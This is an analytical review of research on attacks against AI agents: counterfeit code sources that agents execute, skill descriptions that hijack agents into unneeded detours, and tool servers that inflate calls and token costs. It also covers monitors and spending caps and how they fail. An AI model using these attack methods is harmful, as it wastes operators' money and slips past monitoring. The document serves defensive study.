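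What the agents read before choosing suggests how position leads to execution. In 79 of the original 180 trials, the agent inspected one candidate and stopped, which Xu and colleagues call *early commitment*. All 27 counterfeit executions were among these. In the other 101 trials, the agent compared all three candidates and never ran the counterfeit. The 27 failures are 34% of the 79 early stops, close to the one-third expected if agents that stopped early simply ran whatever was listed first. In all 27 failures, the agent had inspected the counterfeit with the decisive statement visible before running it.

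These figures alone do not show that stopping early caused the failures, because the agents decided for themselves how much to inspect. A more careful model might both compare more sources and judge each one better. To separate these explanations, the researchers had to tell agents how to choose.

Unlike the researchers, an attacker has no reason to leave a counterfeit's position in the list to chance. If an attacker can get it to the top, as the publisher of the false Privacy Filter did with the trending list, the relevant figure from the 1,500 trials is 32.4% (162 of 500), not the 11.1% average.

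### Comparing the candidates

The researchers ran the same 323 units under a baseline and four alternative rules. Each unit was a fixed combination of task, candidates, model and agent setup. Each rule added one sentence to the agent's instructions.

| Added instruction | Counterfeit executions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132 of 323 | 40.9% |
| Inspect the selected source | 82 of 323 | 25.4% |
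| Judge whether each external action is necessary | 74 of 323 | 22.9% |
| Deliberate before choosing | 54 of 323 | 16.7% |
| Compare all candidates | 24 of 323 | 7.4% |

In the original set of 60 trials with the counterfeit placed first, the instruction to compare all candidates reduced executions from 27 to 0. This is much better evidence about cause than the agents' voluntary behaviour, because the researchers assigned the instruction. Inspecting only the selected source helped least. An unnecessary network request may look like a normal part of a program until the reader sees two similar programs that don't make one.

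Comparison works less well the further the decisive statement is from the file the agent invokes. Across deliberation and comparison combined, agents ran the counterfeit in 119 of 574 trials when the statement was in the invoked file, 144 of 574 when it was one import away, and 165 of 572 when it was two imports away. Comparison had a lower failure rate than deliberation at every depth, but its rate also rose with depth. In a separate test with the statement two imports away, agents failed in 31 of 108 trials with deliberation and 6 of 108 with comparison.

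Another experiment tested a stricter measure, in which a controller outside the model required the agent to inspect every local file that a candidate could reach through its imports. The agent still ran the counterfeit in one of 132 trials. This very low rate probably overstates the controller's effect. The total appears to combine 72 trials that include the failure with 60 trials on current releases that had none, and current releases rarely ran the counterfeit in comparable tests without the controller. The remaining failure also shows that requiring an agent to open a file does not ensure that it acts on the contents.

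The instruction's effect also depends on the model. MiniMax M2.5 ran the counterfeit in 17 of 18 trials when told to deliberate and in the same number when told to compare. Its successor, M3, ran it in none of 18 trials when told to compare. The harness seems to matter less. Across eight agent setups using Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7 Plus, the instruction to compare reduced failures from 69 of 192 to 14 of 192.

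### When the counterfeit is the only candidate

Seven releases never ran the counterfeit in the 1,500-trial comparison. To test whether they had recognized it as unacceptable, Xu and colleagues gave each release 25 tasks where the only source was honest and 25 where the only source was the counterfeit. The releases ran the honest source in all 175 of its trials and the counterfeit in 55 of 175. Kimi K3 ran the counterfeit in 14 of its 25 trials, GLM-5.3 in 10, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 9, HY 4 Preview in 8, Grok 4.6 in 7, Qwen3.8 Max in 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.

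A simple model explains how a release can score zero in one test and 14 of 25 in the other. Suppose an agent assigns each source a a level of suspicion r(a). With three sources, it picks the least suspicious one, so it avoids the counterfeit whenever at least one honest source has a lower r. With one source, it leaves the task undone if r is above some threshold t. If r is 0.3 for the counterfeit and 0.1 for the honest sources, and t is 0.5, the agent will always avoid the counterfeit when it has all three sources but always run it when it has no alternative. A zero rate among three sources therefore shows a reliable preference for cleaner code, but not that the agent would reject the counterfeit if it were the only source.

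Xu and colleagues conclude that the zero rates reflect access to safe alternatives "rather than counterfeit rejection." This slightly overstates the case, because the same agents ran every honest source but did not run the counterfeit in 120 of 175 trials. They did respond to what was in the code, though unreliably. With only 25 trials per release, the estimated differences between models are imprecise. The single-source test is also closer to everyday use of skills. A user who has installed one skill for redacting letters has already made the choice, and the agent has nothing to compare it with.

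### Where comparison showed no clear benefit

Two further tasks, held back from the main benchmark, used different forbidden effects. In one, the agent edits a configuration file and the counterfeit also changes the file's metadata. In the other, the agent makes a thumbnail image and the counterfeit also starts an unnecessary process. Agents told to deliberate ran the counterfeit in 26 of 60 trials, and agents told to compare ran it in 25 of 60. These effects are less alarming than a network request, and comparing sources helps only if the agent sees the difference as a reason to choose one over another. In a later round with six current releases and the statement two imports away, agents ran the counterfeit in 0 of 60 and 1 of 60 trials, respectively. The newer models did much better on the same tasks, but comparison again brought no visible gain.

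Real code was harder for the newer models. The researchers planted a harmless network request in nine public Python packages, one at a time. Three of the packages render Markdown, three read TOML files and three read JSON files with comments. Six current releases ran the counterfeit in 36 of 162 trials with deliberation and 26 of 162 with comparison. The difference is 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 13.0), so the data are compatible with comparison having no benefit over deliberation.

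Five of these six releases had a zero rate of counterfeit execution in the main benchmark, which used artificial sources. The sixth, MiniMax M3, accounted for only 54 of the 324 trials, so at least 8 of the 62 counterfeit executions came from the other five. They probably missed these counterfeits because one added statement is harder to spot among independently written packages, which differ in many legitimate ways, than among three programs built from the same template.

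The researchers planted all these effects themselves, so the rates don't measure how common functional counterfeits are in public registries. The success figures also warrant some caution, because the software that launched the trials restarted some runs that had ended before the agent executed anything. When Xu and colleagues rechecked 1,488 trials and counted only each trial's first ending, the number of completed tasks fell from 1,468 to 1,359, while counterfeit executions fell only from 181 to 178.

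SINGED also gives agents no way to check who published the code, because its sources differ only in the code itself. This isolates how well agents judge code, but a real user might have the publisher's name as a clue. On Hugging Face, for example, the genuine Privacy Filter was listed under the account name openai and the copy under Open-OSS.

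## Inflated paths caused by a skill's text

A skill's text alone can waste a user's time and money without triggering any event that a task contract forbids, whereas a functional counterfeit contains code that does something forbidden. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published an attack of this kind that relies on text, which they call Convergent Detour Hijacking. After publishing one skill, the attacker cannot change its text or intervene in any other way, and sees neither the victim's requests nor the tools' replies. An agent that loads the skill still completes the user's task, but it also calls legitimate skills that the task did not need.

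### From selection to detour

The attacker's skill, called the *coordinator*, uses both texts that progressive disclosure shows the agent: its description and its body. The description makes the skill look relevant to a whole area of work without presenting it as a replacement for any existing skill, so the agent selects it alongside the honest ones. The body presents extra steps as if the task required them. Honest skills carry out a limited number of these steps before the agent returns to the original request. In one example, the agent checks the system's readiness and network connection before handling a request about a password vault.

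The limit on the detour helps the attacker, because the user would notice an endless detour when it timed out or spoiled the task. *Clawdrain* (2026) had already used an OpenClaw skill to raise costs while keeping the final answer correct, but that skill relied on a companion script, whereas Convergent Detour Hijacking needs only text.

The attack also needs the agent to choose skills by their descriptions before reading their instructions, and descriptions are a poor basis for that choice. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that editing only a tool's description could make GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) applies the same idea to skills by offering an agent an original skill and a copy that differs only in its description, so a preference for the copy reflects the wording.

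In such experiments, the altered skill competes with the original for the same job. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) notes that this bias affects commerce as well as security, because it directs work away from rival publishers. Getting a coordinator selected is easier, because the agent doesn't have to reject another skill. If the coordinator did displace the honest skills, the user's task would probably fail.

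Operators can limit a description's influence. OpenClaw's documentation page *Skills* advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. An operator can give each agent a list of permitted skills. Another setting keeps a skill out of the model's normal prompt, so the model cannot select it on its own and the user has to ask for it by name. This removes the description's influence but is less convenient.

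### The four-part definition

The definition compares two runs of the same task x. One uses the clean registry S₀, and the other uses S₀ plus the coordinator h. Λₕ(x) is the set of skills that the agent loads in the second run. Γ₀(x) and Γₕ(x) are the sequences of skills that it invokes in the first and second run, and y₀(x) and yₕ(x) are the outputs. The coordinator has hijacked the task if four conditions hold:

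1. *Hijacking*: the agent selected and loaded the coordinator, h ∈ Λₕ(x).
2. *Retention*: every skill invoked in the clean run also appears in the second run, Skills(Γ₀(x)) ⊆ Skills(Γₕ(x)).
3. *Detour*: the second run invokes at least one further skill from the clean registry, (Skills(Γₕ(x)) \ Skills(Γ₀(x))) ∩ S₀ ≠ ∅.
4. *Convergence*: both runs complete the task, Eval(x, y₀(x)) = Eval(x, yₕ(x)) = 1.

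The attack's success rate is the share of tasks meeting all four conditions, among those that the agent completes in the clean run.

The conditions don't cover tokens or time, and one additional skill is enough. Because the definition compares sets, it would exclude a detour that called the same skill ten times instead of once. It also applies regardless of why the additional skill appeared. An agent that repeats a task with nothing new installed may happen to use one more skill than before. If this happens in a run that also loaded the coordinator, it counts as a hijacking. A success rate would be easier to interpret if we knew how often two clean runs of the same task satisfy the last three conditions.

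### Results for six models

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment on OpenClaw. They sorted its 53 default skills into nine groups by function, each with its own coordinator. GPT-5.5 wrote tasks that each needed at least two skills. After removing duplicates, the researchers used 45 tasks to develop the coordinators' descriptions and kept 491 for the evaluation. For each task, they installed only the matching coordinator. The agents worked in an isolated virtual machine, with simulated versions of skills that needed outside accounts or particular platforms.

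Each model attempted every task once with the coordinator and once without. Four annotators, who had no part in building the attack, judged whether each run completed its task. They saw the request, the answer and any files or other artifacts, but not the skills used, the cost or whether the run included the coordinator. They were unanimous on 96.3% of the runs.

| Model | Loaded the coordinator | Tasks completed, clean / with coordinator | Tokens | Time | Added skill calls | Success rate |
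|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.0% | 93.5% / 94.2% | +73.8% | +45.3% | +1.66 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0% | 93.6% / 94.3% | +66.9% | +92.5% | +2.20 | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.4% | 93.0% / 94.1% | +49.6% | −10.5% | +1.65 | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 81.4% | 93.2% / 93.8% | +68.4% | +10.2% | +1.43 | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84.3% | 94.3% / 92.8% | +78.8% | +3.4% | +2.02 | 80.2% |
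| MiniMax-M3 | 96.6% | 93.8% / 93.4% | +80.8% | +27.0% | +1.43 | 80.5% |

The figures for tokens, time and calls cover only tasks where the agent loaded the coordinator and completed both runs. Completion rates barely moved, so an operator who monitored only task success would have noticed nothing. Time changed much less consistently than token use, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash finished faster. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in caching and scheduling on the providers' servers. When the agents handled two tasks in one session, they loaded the coordinator in 82% to 95% of cases, and token use rose by 37% to 107%.

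In a separate test, four of the models saw only the skills' names and descriptions and listed the ones they would use. They picked the coordinator in 4.8% to 14.2% of tasks, but the same models loaded it in at least 78% of full runs. The researchers' reasoning predicts the opposite, because they argue that a working agent may answer from its own knowledge and load nothing. Perhaps a working agent is less selective than a model asked for a list because it can open another skill at any step. The experiment doesn't settle why the results differ, but it suggests that asking a model which skills it would choose is a poor way to screen for such attacks.

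The high loading rates also depend on the tasks. Three experienced OpenClaw users, who had not worked on the benchmark or the attack, wrote 30 requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed all of them in both conditions but loaded the coordinator for only 10 (33%), compared with 80% on the benchmark. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 51%, but the drop is too large to be chance alone. The descriptions had been tuned on tasks from the same generator as the benchmark, which probably explains some of the drop. Some of the new requests also combined skills from different groups, and those runs included only the first group's coordinator.

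All 10 runs that loaded the coordinator met the definition, with 45.3% more tokens and 2.6 more skill calls on average. If the other 20 requests used as many tokens as before, the average increase over all 30 would be about 15%. This is a better estimate of the extra tokens an ordinary user might use than the figures in the table, though it still applies only if the user has installed a coordinator suited to the work.

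### Why two extra calls cost so much

An increase of one or two skill calls may seem too small to raise token use by more than half. The explanation lies in the agent loop, because every call to the model resends the history so far. Suppose that the first call sends k tokens and that each later call sends m more than the one before. Over n calls, the total input is

k + (k + m) + … + (k + (n − 1)m) = nk + mn(n − 1)/2.

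For illustration, let k = 10,000 and m = 1,000. Five calls send 50,000 + 10,000 = 60,000 tokens, and seven calls send 70,000 + 21,000 = 91,000. The number of calls rises by 40% and the input by 52%. Of the additional 31,000 tokens, 20,000 come from sending the opening 10,000 twice more.

A large k is realistic for OpenClaw, which reloads configuration files, memory and the full conversation each time, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), which tests language-model agents that control drones, also counts tokens cumulatively. It adds up the input and output of every call, including the repeated instructions and history.

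The formula leaves out the instructions that the agent loads. If the coordinator's body is 3,000 tokens long and enters the history after the first of the seven calls, the agent resends it with each of the other six. The extra 18,000 tokens bring the total to 109,000, which is 82% more than the five-call run. The total could be higher still, because the benign skills called during the detour have bodies too, and a single skill call may take several calls to the model.

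However, providers usually charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored in a cache, so a 52% rise in input would not necessarily raise the bill by 52%. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five coding tasks. With 96.3% of the input coming from the cache, newly written output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Extra calls still cost money because the model usually writes something new in each one, and Smékal found a correlation of 0.953 between the logarithms of cost and the number of turns.

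### How much of the growth comes from the coordinator

The formula shows how extra calls could produce the measured growth, but not that the coordinator caused them. The best test is an ablation, which removes one part of the attack at a time. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 90 tasks and excluded one that the clean agent failed. The *attract-only* version keeps the tuned description but has a neutral body. The *detour-only* version keeps the body but has a generic description that rarely gets the skill selected.

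The paper gives average changes over all 89 tasks and, in a separate table, over only those where the agent loaded the coordinator. The last column below gives the averages for the remaining tasks, calculated from these two sets of figures.

| Version | Tasks that loaded it | All 89 tasks | Loaded | Not loaded (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 70 | +57.9% tokens, +2.01 calls | +57.9% tokens, +2.01 calls | +57.9% tokens, +2.01 calls |
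| Detour-only | 3 | +29.1% tokens, +1.08 calls | +44.4% tokens, +1.67 calls | +28.6% tokens, +1.06 calls |
| Attract-only | 70 | +29.1% tokens, +0.22 calls | +26.4% tokens, +1.16 calls | +39.0% tokens, −3.24 calls |

In 86 of the 89 detour-only runs, the agent never read the coordinator's body, so the body cannot have changed what the agent did. Token use still rose by 28.6%, and the agent made about one more skill call. If these 86 runs show roughly what happens without an attack, only about half of the increase under the full attack (29.3 percentage points of token use and 0.95 skill calls) can be attributed to the attack.

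Averaging percentages accounts for some of the unexplained growth, because a doubling counts as +100% but a halving only as −50%. Suppose a task uses either 100 or 200 tokens, at random, and the coordinator has no effect. The four equally likely pairs of runs give ratios of 1, 2, ½ and 1, whose mean is 1.125, an apparent increase of 12.5%. In Smékal's study, repeated runs of the same task typically varied by a factor of 1.34 (one geometric standard deviation). If that variation is lognormal, it would produce an apparent increase of about 9%. The factor would have to be about 1.65 to produce the whole 28.6%.

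This bias doesn't affect the number of calls, because Liu and colleagues report it as a plain difference. Random variation should mostly cancel out over 86 pairs of runs. Chance alone could plausibly produce an average increase of 1.06 calls only if the difference within a pair had a standard deviation of around five calls, which is a lot when most tasks require two skills. Other explanations are possible. A description can influence planning even when the agent doesn't load the skill, because it stays in the prompt. The clean runs may also have differed from the others in some unnoticed way, such as when they took place.

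The tables may contain errors. The full attack's figures for tokens, cached tokens, time and calls are the same whether averaged over 89 tasks or 70. Both sets can be right only if the 19 runs that never loaded the coordinator had the same average growth as the 70 that did, and a copying mistake seems more likely. The attract-only figures are just as strange, because if they are correct, the runs that ignored the coordinator made over three fewer skill calls than their clean counterparts but used 39% more tokens.

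Repeating the clean runs would have settled much of this, but Liu and colleagues report no repeats. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where the model allowed it, but this doesn't make agents repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that success rates varied at least as much at temperature zero as at higher settings. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) explains that a model's output can vary with how the server groups requests, even when the model always picks the most likely next word. That study therefore repeated both conditions for one of its two models.

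Cost varies substantially between identical runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran agents four times on each problem and found that the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) found a wide spread in repeated runs of GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks it used.

The comparison between the full attack and the attract-only version is the strongest evidence that the detour is real. The two had the same tuned description and were meant to differ only in the body, and the agent loaded each in 70 tasks. In the tasks where it was loaded, the attract-only version increased token use by 26.4% and added 1.16 calls. The full attack increased token use by 57.9% and added 2.01 calls. If the full attack's figures also cover only the tasks where it was loaded, the body probably does lengthen the path, but by considerably less than the headline figures suggest.

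### Honest skills that add work

Extra work of this size doesn't show that a skill is malicious. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without an honest skill on 49 software tasks. With the skill, the pass rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, while the agent used on average 1.91 times as many tokens. The median ratio was just 1.09, however, and the mean falls to about 1.49 without one task that had a ratio of 22. On some other tasks, the agent used a small fraction of the tokens it had needed without the skill. Zhou and colleagues warn that they cannot estimate the variation within a task from one run per condition, and they call their comparison descriptive, not causal. The same caution applies to the detour experiment, whose tables give means but no medians.

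Claude passed at least 90% of the tests without a skill on 37 tasks. On 12 of these, it used at least 1.5 times as many tokens with the skill and did no better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent may keep following the process a skill prescribes after it has achieved the result. A well-meaning skill author can therefore cause the same kind of waste as an attacker.

*Signal or Noise?* (2026) found that benign skills for web development raised token use by 72% to 91% for three models, compared with 50% to 81% for the six models in the detour experiment. For a fourth model the increase was 394%, partly because some runs without skills failed early and so used few tokens. Skills can also reduce token use, but the effect varies. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), they reduced the tokens spent per completed task in all eight settings of one benchmark but increased them in seven of nine settings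 of another.

### When a step is necessary

In a paired-run comparison, a step counts as unnecessary if the agent got the result without it in the clean run, but agents also waste effort when nothing has manipulated them. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) examined 100 runs of a leading coding agent by hand and found waste in almost all of them. *DetourBench* (2026) uses tasks with a known minimum number of actions. On one task that needed at least 15 actions, five models always succeeded, but their average counts ranged from 17.0 to 21.7. Neither the best nor the worst model repeated any action, so the extra actions were valid exploration that turned out to be unnecessary.

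A stricter approach tests each step separately. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes a step from a successful run, replays the rest, and calls the step necessary if the task then fails. In its example, an agent has to put a clean knife on a side table and first looks in two drawers that don't contain one. The task can still be completed without those searches, so they count as redundant, but the agent could not have known which drawers to skip. The test would also count any safety check that found nothing wrong as redundant, because the run succeeds without it.

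*LAMB* (2026) avoids this hindsight by judging a step only on what the agent knew beforehand. A step is redundant if it reveals no new information, changes nothing relevant to the task and isn't a precondition for a later step. Searching an unopened drawer wouldn't count as redundant, but neither would many steps in a detour. Checking the network connection, for example, tells the agent something new even if the task never depended on it. A stricter version could require the information to be relevant to the request, but the coordinator's body is written to make irrelevant checks seem relevant.

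Comparing how often a step occurs across repeated runs is more practical than judging whether a single step was needed. If an agent checks the network connection in 1 of 20 clean runs and in 18 of 20 with the coordinator installed, the coordinator almost certainly caused the increase. Whether the check is worthwhile remains a matter of judgement, since a precaution that is useless in a simulated environment may occasionally help on a real network.

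Smaller effects take more runs to detect. With variation like that in Smékal's study, an evaluator would need about 8 runs of each kind on a single task to have an 80% chance of detecting a 58% rise in tokens at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 29% rise would take about 22 of each.

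## Inflated paths caused by a tool's replies, and limits on spending

An attacker who publishes only text, as in Convergent Detour Hijacking, has to guess in advance what will keep an agent busy, but one who controls a tool server can see each call during the run and choose the reply. The attacker can reply that the job is still in progress, request another call, and return the true result only after several rounds. None of these replies looks strange by itself, because many legitimate services also need more than one request.

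Earlier attacks on language models mostly tried to make the model write one very long answer. A single reply can contain at most M tokens, which limits the cost of such an attack. A tool server that gets the model to make n calls, and write out long arguments for each, raises the limit to n × M tokens.

### Results with a simulated agent

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such servers on six models. They took requests from two benchmarks, ToolBench (261 requests) and BFCL (203), each of which needed one tool. They replaced each tool's server with a malicious version that offered the same functions and eventually returned the same result. The models wrote an average of 57,255 to 90,298 tokens per request with the malicious servers, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 87 to 1,298 with the honest ones. With M set at 16,384 and a budget of six tool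 calls, the ceiling was about 98,000 tokens, and some of the averages came close to it.

The largest increase was a factor of 658, for Mistral Large on BFCL (from 87 tokens to 57,255 under attack). The small baseline contributed as much to that factor as the attack did. Seed-32B produced more tokens under attack, 85,037 on ToolBench, but its factor was only 66 because it normally produced 1,298. The factors count only output tokens, so the bill for a deployed agent, where most tokens are input, would rise by much less.

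Most runs with malicious servers still completed the task. With honest servers, the models succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests. With malicious servers, 76% to 96% of requests both succeeded and showed the inflation. The gap between these rates averaged nine percentage points across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and ranged from 2 to 19. The loss of task success could be smaller, because the rate for malicious servers excludes any requests that succeeded without inflation.

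If an organization runs the model on its own hardware, the attack also slows down other users' work. A legitimate workload on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed during the attack, and energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560.

All six models date from 2024 and 2025. The agent was simulated, its tools returned placeholder results, and each task involved a single tool. Agents in real use have more tools, and this difference matters.

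### The same method in OpenClaw

*Clawdrain* applied the method to a real OpenClaw installation with three commercial models. The skill's companion script acts as the server. The table compares the median cost of an ordinary request with the cost when the skill was active, at three levels of severity.

| Model | Ordinary request | With the skill | Growth in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.081 to $0.286 | 4.3× to 16.4× |
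| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.021 to $0.023 | 2.7× to 2.9× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $0.743 to $1.011 | 3.8× to 5.1× |

The agents returned the expected result in eight of the nine combinations. The exception, Claude at the most severe level, was also the most expensive combination and would have cost a user about a dollar.

These factors are far below 658, partly because an ordinary OpenClaw request already uses 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. The agents also had a shell, so they could write a short script to produce the long text that the skill required. DeepSeek did this early on, and Gemini did it after writing some of the text itself. No model's median output exceeded 5,333 tokens. The extra cost came mainly from resending a growing history with each additional call.

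The dollar figures are upper limits because they ignore discounts for cached text, which made up over 90% of the input at the most severe level. Caching doesn't necessarily reduce the growth factor, since ordinary requests get the discount too. If cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, Claude's input cost would rise 3.1-fold instead of 5.1-fold, but Gemini's would still rise 16.4-fold.

In one Gemini run, the skill added nine model calls, six calls to its script and 56 seconds, a delay users might notice. A chat window would show the repeated calls, but in a scheduled job they might go unnoticed until someone read the logs or the bill.

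### Replies that stay in the history

A padded reply costs money again each time the agent resends it. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) studied this effect in 243 sessions across six model families. These included GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, so many of the models were no newer than those in *Beyond Max Tokens*. In the attack sessions, a remote tool returned plausible material with padding or requests for long output, and encouraged further calls.

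Their highest reported amplification is 14,293, but it isn't comparable with the 658. If pᵢ is the input of the i-th model call, they divide the total input of the session by the input of the first call:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / p₁

Any session with several calls scores above 1, and one benign session reached 209. The score also depends heavily on the length of the first prompt. If each reply adds 800 tokens and the agent makes 20 calls, the replies add 152,000 input tokens in total. The score is then 3,060 if the first prompt has 50 tokens, but only about 50 if it has 5,000, although the attack adds the same number of tokens in both cases.

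Attack sessions for which a price was available cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive of nine honest sessions cost $0.025. Another test compared attack and honest sessions of four tool calls each. All 40 sessions completed their task, and the attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the honest sessions. Padding adds little to the bill over so few calls, and the large bills come from attacks that keep the agent making more calls.

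An operator can't rely on a model to stop early on its own, though some do. Llama 3.3 ended all nine runs of the simplest attack within two turns, but its score ranged from 1 to over 2,400 in eleven runs of a variant that changed the form of the tool's replies.

### Endless checks with a truthful tool

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which every reply from the tool is true. The attacker is a customer of an online business service who pays a flat subscription, and the victim is the provider, which pays for the agent's model calls. The customer supplies a tool that reports whether a background job, such as the synchronization of a staff directory, has finished. The customer then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the job is done before stopping. As long as new updates keep arriving, the job remains unfinished and the agent keeps checking.

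The study used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on selected tasks from existing benchmarks, with simulated background updates. On five benchmarks of business work, tool calls rose by a factor of 10.3 (geometric mean). Every run passed the original task's checks, which don't cover the added confirmation. The highest factor, 93.88, came from Sonnet 5 on the AppWorld benchmark, where API requests rose from 29 to about 2,700. AppWorld limited the agent to 60 steps, but its agents act by writing code. One step can presumably contain many requests, so a cap on steps is a poor substitute for a cap on requests.

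In a smaller comparison, total tokens rose 8.7-fold at the median. Yu and colleagues estimate that the increase would be only 1.6-fold if resent text were counted once, so the bill would depend heavily on cache discounts.

The attack needs both the tool and the request. In control runs with one model, the agent never called the tool when the request didn't mention the job. When the request mentioned the job but no updates were arriving, the agent checked once and finished after five calls in total. With continuous updates, it made 40 calls and hit its limit. A reviewer who examines the tool alone sees a short program that truthfully reports a status. Five scanners flagged none of the 22 tools tested, and the best of four research detectors flagged six.

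An honest customer could cause the same loop by accident, because waiting for a job to finish is a reasonable request. Server developers can help prevent this by defining what "finished" means. When the tool reported only on the updates that existed at the first check, the agent stopped normally after a median of 22 calls.

### Overruns without an attacker

Agents also overspend when nobody is attacking them. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed overruns from public GitHub issues, covering 21 frameworks between 2023 and 2026. A single retry loop that spends a few cents per attempt can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Because Khan searched for overruns, the catalogue shows that they recur in independent projects but not how common they are.

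*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces accidental loops to feedback paths in an agent's code that have no effective limit, and presents a tool that searches for them by analysing the code without running it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, chat and files fell into costly conversational loops. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending. Such a process can keep running after the model has stopped, so a cap on model calls would not end it.

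A malicious server can produce a similar path. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) registered one alongside normal tools and used it to draw agents into cycles of individually plausible calls. Zhang and colleagues cite a 142-fold increase in tokens from that work. The loops also made the agents worse at their tasks, so an output check has some chance of detecting the attack.

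The record of a single run is rarely enough to tell whether someone caused a loop deliberately. Even the technical cause can be hard to identify. When two people sorted the entries in Khan's catalogue by mechanism, their agreement was only moderate (κ = 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Repeated runs without the suspect server are more useful, because a loop that persists in them probably comes from the agent's code or the task.

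### One cap for every task

A spending cap is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to judge intent. Its weakness is that honest tasks vary so much in cost. Suppose the costs of an agent's honest tasks follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 cents and a geometric standard deviation of 2, so that about two-thirds of the tasks cost between 5 and 20 cents. The table shows what share of these tasks each of two caps would stop.

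| Cap per task | Honest tasks | Same tasks, costs up 50% | Same tasks, costs up 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1% | 4% | Nearly all |
| $0.15 | 28% | 50% | Nearly all |

The 50-cent cap stops the 100-fold inflation, but only after the agent has spent five times the cost of a typical task. It hardly affects the 50% inflation, which raises the cost of a typical task from 10 to 15 cents, well within the normal range. The 15-cent cap stops half of the tasks inflated this way, but it also stops more than a quarter of the uninflated ones, all of them long.

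The smaller inflation can also cost more in total. If it affected 10,000 tasks a month under the 50-cent cap, it would add nearly $600 to the bill, while 1,000 tasks that each ran up to the cap would cost $500 altogether.

Separate caps for different kinds of task would help, because costs vary less within each kind. If one kind of task has the same median but a geometric standard deviation of only 1.2, the 15-cent cap stops about 1% of its legitimate runs and still half of the inflated ones.

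In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, too, limits on tokens and tool calls bounded the worst case without preventing the damage. With most models, the inflated runs still completed their task and used as much of the allowance as possible.

Zhang and colleagues measured how tight limits affect honest tasks. A limit of five consecutive rounds of tool calls stopped all 60 honest tasks of 8 to 12 steps. In another test, 13 of 24 long tasks succeeded with a fixed budget of $0.10. Success rose to 22 of 24 when the agent could unlock a budget of up to $0.16 by reaching milestones that the host program verified, while the average cost rose only from 9.9 to 11.3 cents.

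This doesn't establish that the milestones themselves helped, because no group had a flat budget of $0.16. Run order also mattered, as the fixed-budget version succeeded on 4 of 12 tasks when it ran first and 9 of 12 when it ran second, probably because the second run could reuse cached text. Verified milestones do have a clear advantage over a larger flat budget, because a stalling server can't unlock more money just by reporting progress.

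### Making a cap hold

The program has to check the spending cap before each call, because afterwards the money is already spent. This is easy for a single agent. In Khan's tests, a four-line counter kept all 30 runs within budget. Agents that work in parallel are harder to control. If $1 remains and two agents check the balance before either has paid for an 80-cent call, both go ahead and together spend $1.60. In a test of this kind, agents sharing an unprotected counter exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, but they never did when the counter let only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money.

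The check also needs an estimate of what the next call will cost. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so near the cap it can refuse calls that the budget would have covered. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer removed nearly all of this excess, but took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. For models that reason before answering, providers also bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on output tokens doesn't cover, so operators have to rely mainly on the provider's controls.

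Few public tool servers limit tokens, rates, calls or spending. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 code repositories for such limits, and only 71 had at least one. Their absence matters less because a malicious server is unlikely to enforce limits on itself. The limits belong in the host program, which the scan did not cover.

### Loop detection, component budgets and shorter histories

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of monitoring, and each flagged fewer than 3% of the attack runs. In one, they asked the model to reflect on its own behaviour. In the other, two safety models judged the complete record of the run. The safety models look for harmful content, which a tedious procedure doesn't contain.

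Zhang and colleagues did better with a monitor that measures how much the prompt grows from one call to the next, regardless of its meaning. Combined with limits on prompt size, calls and spending, it stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed, and the growth monitor was nearly always the first to react. It raised a false alarm in only 2 of 1,050 benign runs, but those runs averaged about three turns, and opening a long document for a harmless task will also make an agent's prompt jump. A detour through a few ordinary skills would probably add too little text at a time to trigger the monitor.

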